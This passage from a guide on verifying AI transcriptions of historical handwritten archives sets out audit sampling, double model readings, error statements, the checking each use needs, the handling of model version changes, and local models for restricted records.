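| Read a random sample of the agreed items blind | 3,000 items | 1 minute | 50 |
| Read whole pages for missing entries | 300 pages | 10 minutes | 50 |
| Total | | | 219 |

Checking every disagreement in the text, with the same pilot and audits, would take 1,200 hours. This estimate uses assumed times, which should be replaced with times measured in the pilot.

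At the error rate in Humphries's test, about ten of the 3,000 sampled items would be wrong. The overseer could then be 95% confident that 0.16% to 0.61% of the agreed items, or roughly 1,500 to 5,900, are wrong. A sample of 600 would probably contain only about two errors, too few for a useful estimate. The 3,000 items should come from as many different pages as possible, because errors cluster.

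The saving comes from checking only the names, dates and sums. About 260,000 wrong words would remain in the rest of the text, and anyone who quotes a letter from the collection needs to know that nobody has checked its wording.

### The order of work

No project described here has published results for the whole sequence below, but people have tested several of its steps.

1. Run a pilot on random pages that people have transcribed without seeing the AI's text. The Greifswald project did something similar with 900 lines of legal records. The sample has to be large enough to be useful. The University of Virginia Library's *Gamechanger* describes a trial with 15 documents spanning 600 years, which can help a library compare models but can't give it an error rate for any one century.
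2. Have at least two models read each page separately, and keep both readings. Humphries tested this on fifty English pages, and Yi on printed French directories. The Havana prison project also compares blind double readings but gives no counts of the errors they catch.
3. Send disagreements to a person who can see the image. The fur-trade test supports checking all of them. Checking only the items that support a claim is a proposal, and the saving above comes from arithmetic rather than a trial.
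4. Draw a random sample of the finished output, including values on which the models agree, and read it blind. The Text Creation Partnership used random checks to accept or reject typed books. An audit of agreed values on this scale is still only a proposal for AI readings of handwriting.
5. Publish an error statement. Haaf and colleagues did this for double-keyed German books, but none of the three AI projects above gives comparable figures.
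6. Repeat the pilot and audit whenever the model, its settings or the kind of page changes. Tests of successive models show why this is necessary, but nobody has measured how much damage a routine of repeat tests prevents.

The overseer should set the acceptable error rate before step 4. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the audit finds. If the audit fails, the overseer can have people read more of the affected field, or publish the text for searching only.

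An error statement for the invented collection might read:

> Three AI models read these pages; their versions and settings are listed below. Staff checked every name, date and sum on which the models differed. They then checked 3,000 of those on which the models agreed against the images and found 10 wrong, so the error rate for these is probably between 0.16% and 0.61%. Three of 300 whole pages had a missing entry. Nobody has checked the rest of the text, but in a pilot of 100 pages, 1.4% of its words were wrong.

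It is short enough to put on the download page, where people who use only the spreadsheet will see it.

### How much checking does each use need?

For a search index, the pilot and a small audit may be enough. If 10% of words are wrong, a search for a first name and surname will miss a given entry about 19% of the time. If the person appears on three pages, the search will miss all three only 0.7% of the time if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a model that turns an unusual surname into a common one could do so on every page. The user would then wrongly conclude that the person isn't in the archive, so the search page should suggest alternative spellings and show the images.

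A statistical series can be usable despite many errors if they are small and someone has estimated their overall effect. Coal appears in more than 101,000 cargo entries in the port books, so it would still be the most common cargo if a few hundred entries were misread. Tonnage totals are more sensitive to single errors. Lambert and colleagues count 110 Dorset ships in 1572–73, with a total of 1,937 tons. If an AI read one 30-ton ship as 300 tons, the county's total would rise by 14%, and its growth over the next decade would appear to be 72% instead of 96%. The overseer should check every extreme value and a random sample of the rest. Sampling each period separately would show whether the errors create a false trend.

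A scholarly edition needs people to check every word. Humphries, who is optimistic about AI transcription, says it can provide only a starting point for critical editions. Proofreading 100,000 pages twice, at ten minutes per page each time, would take about 33,000 hours, so editors would have to choose which documents to check this way. The rest could remain a clearly labelled, searchable archive.

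Evidence about a named person also needs a complete check, but only of the records that concern that person. A low error rate for the database doesn't show that one prisoner's conviction is recorded correctly. Two people should separately read the full page, including headings, deletions and marginal notes, and confirm the person's role as well as the name. If each reader spends ten minutes per person, a report on 500 people takes about 167 hours of work to check. If a reading is still uncertain, the report should say so beside the person's name, because a general warning in the introduction is easy to miss.

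### When the model changes

Humphries reports in the replies on Generative History that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 1.91% of words wrong on the lenient count, up from 1.33% for Gemini 3 Pro, the withdrawn model it replaced. Over 20 million words, that is about 116,000 more errors. Claude Opus 4.8 is also worse at this task than Opus 4.7, which had been much better than 4.6. Humphries thinks the companies aren't optimising for historical handwriting, so a change that improves a model at other tasks can make it worse at this one.

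Repeating the pilot is cheap because the human transcriptions already exist. At 25 cents a page, running a new model on 100 pages costs $25. The overseer can do this before switching models, and every month or so in case the company has changed the model without announcing it. These pages should stay private, and the new output still needs a fresh random audit.

The old model's transcriptions don't become less accurate when the company withdraws the model. The overseer can keep them, label them with the old version and report the old and new models' error rates separately. If the new model is better and the archive decides to reread everything, the software must not overwrite values that people have checked. Where the new reading differs from a checked value, someone should look again, because either the person or the new model may be wrong.

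### When images can't leave the archive

Comparing Gemini with Claude means sending every image to two outside companies, which may be impossible for medical files, police records or material that a donor has restricted. Lo's toolkit gives archivists five questions for requests they don't know how to classify. If the answer to any of them is "yes" or "unknown", they treat the request as one to train a model. The first question is whether the tool sends material to a server that the archive doesn't control. Taken literally, this would cover an ordinary transcription request to Gemini or Claude, even if the company promised not to train on the images. The archive would then have to refuse unless it could trace the outputs and enforce an order to stop.

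Some services offer partial safeguards. FromThePage's *ai & crowdsourcing* (2026) promises to run AI only with explicit permission, to log every use, and to document what data the service sends to AI providers. These commitments help an archive make an informed decision, but its images still leave its control.

An archive can instead run the models on its own machines, as the team that studied the Uruguayan dictatorship's records did. Hastings and Weymouth (2026), in *Transparent Practices*, tested several kinds of software while building an in-house recognition tool. They concluded that older neural networks fit archival ethics better than large language models, which may fabricate text, but that the choice depends on what each institution can manage. An archive could use both, with a local vision-language model for the main reading and an older neural network as an independent check.

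The second reading will probably be less accurate, so people will have more to check. With a second reader as weak as the original Transkribus Titan model was on the fur-trade pages, 100,000 pages would produce at least 2.3 million disagreements and 3,200 hours of checking. Comparing only the one million names, dates and sums would reduce this to about 160 hours, if the models disagree on them at the same rate. Targeted checking is therefore more valuable to a restricted archive than to an open one.

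The checkers need permission to see the records too, so the archive can't pass the work to online volunteers. It may have only a few staff who are both authorised and able to read the handwriting. They should prioritise the blind audit and records about named people, since an internal search tool is still usable with more errors. An outside auditor could read a random sample on the archive's premises, and the archive could publish the resulting error rates without releasing any images or names.
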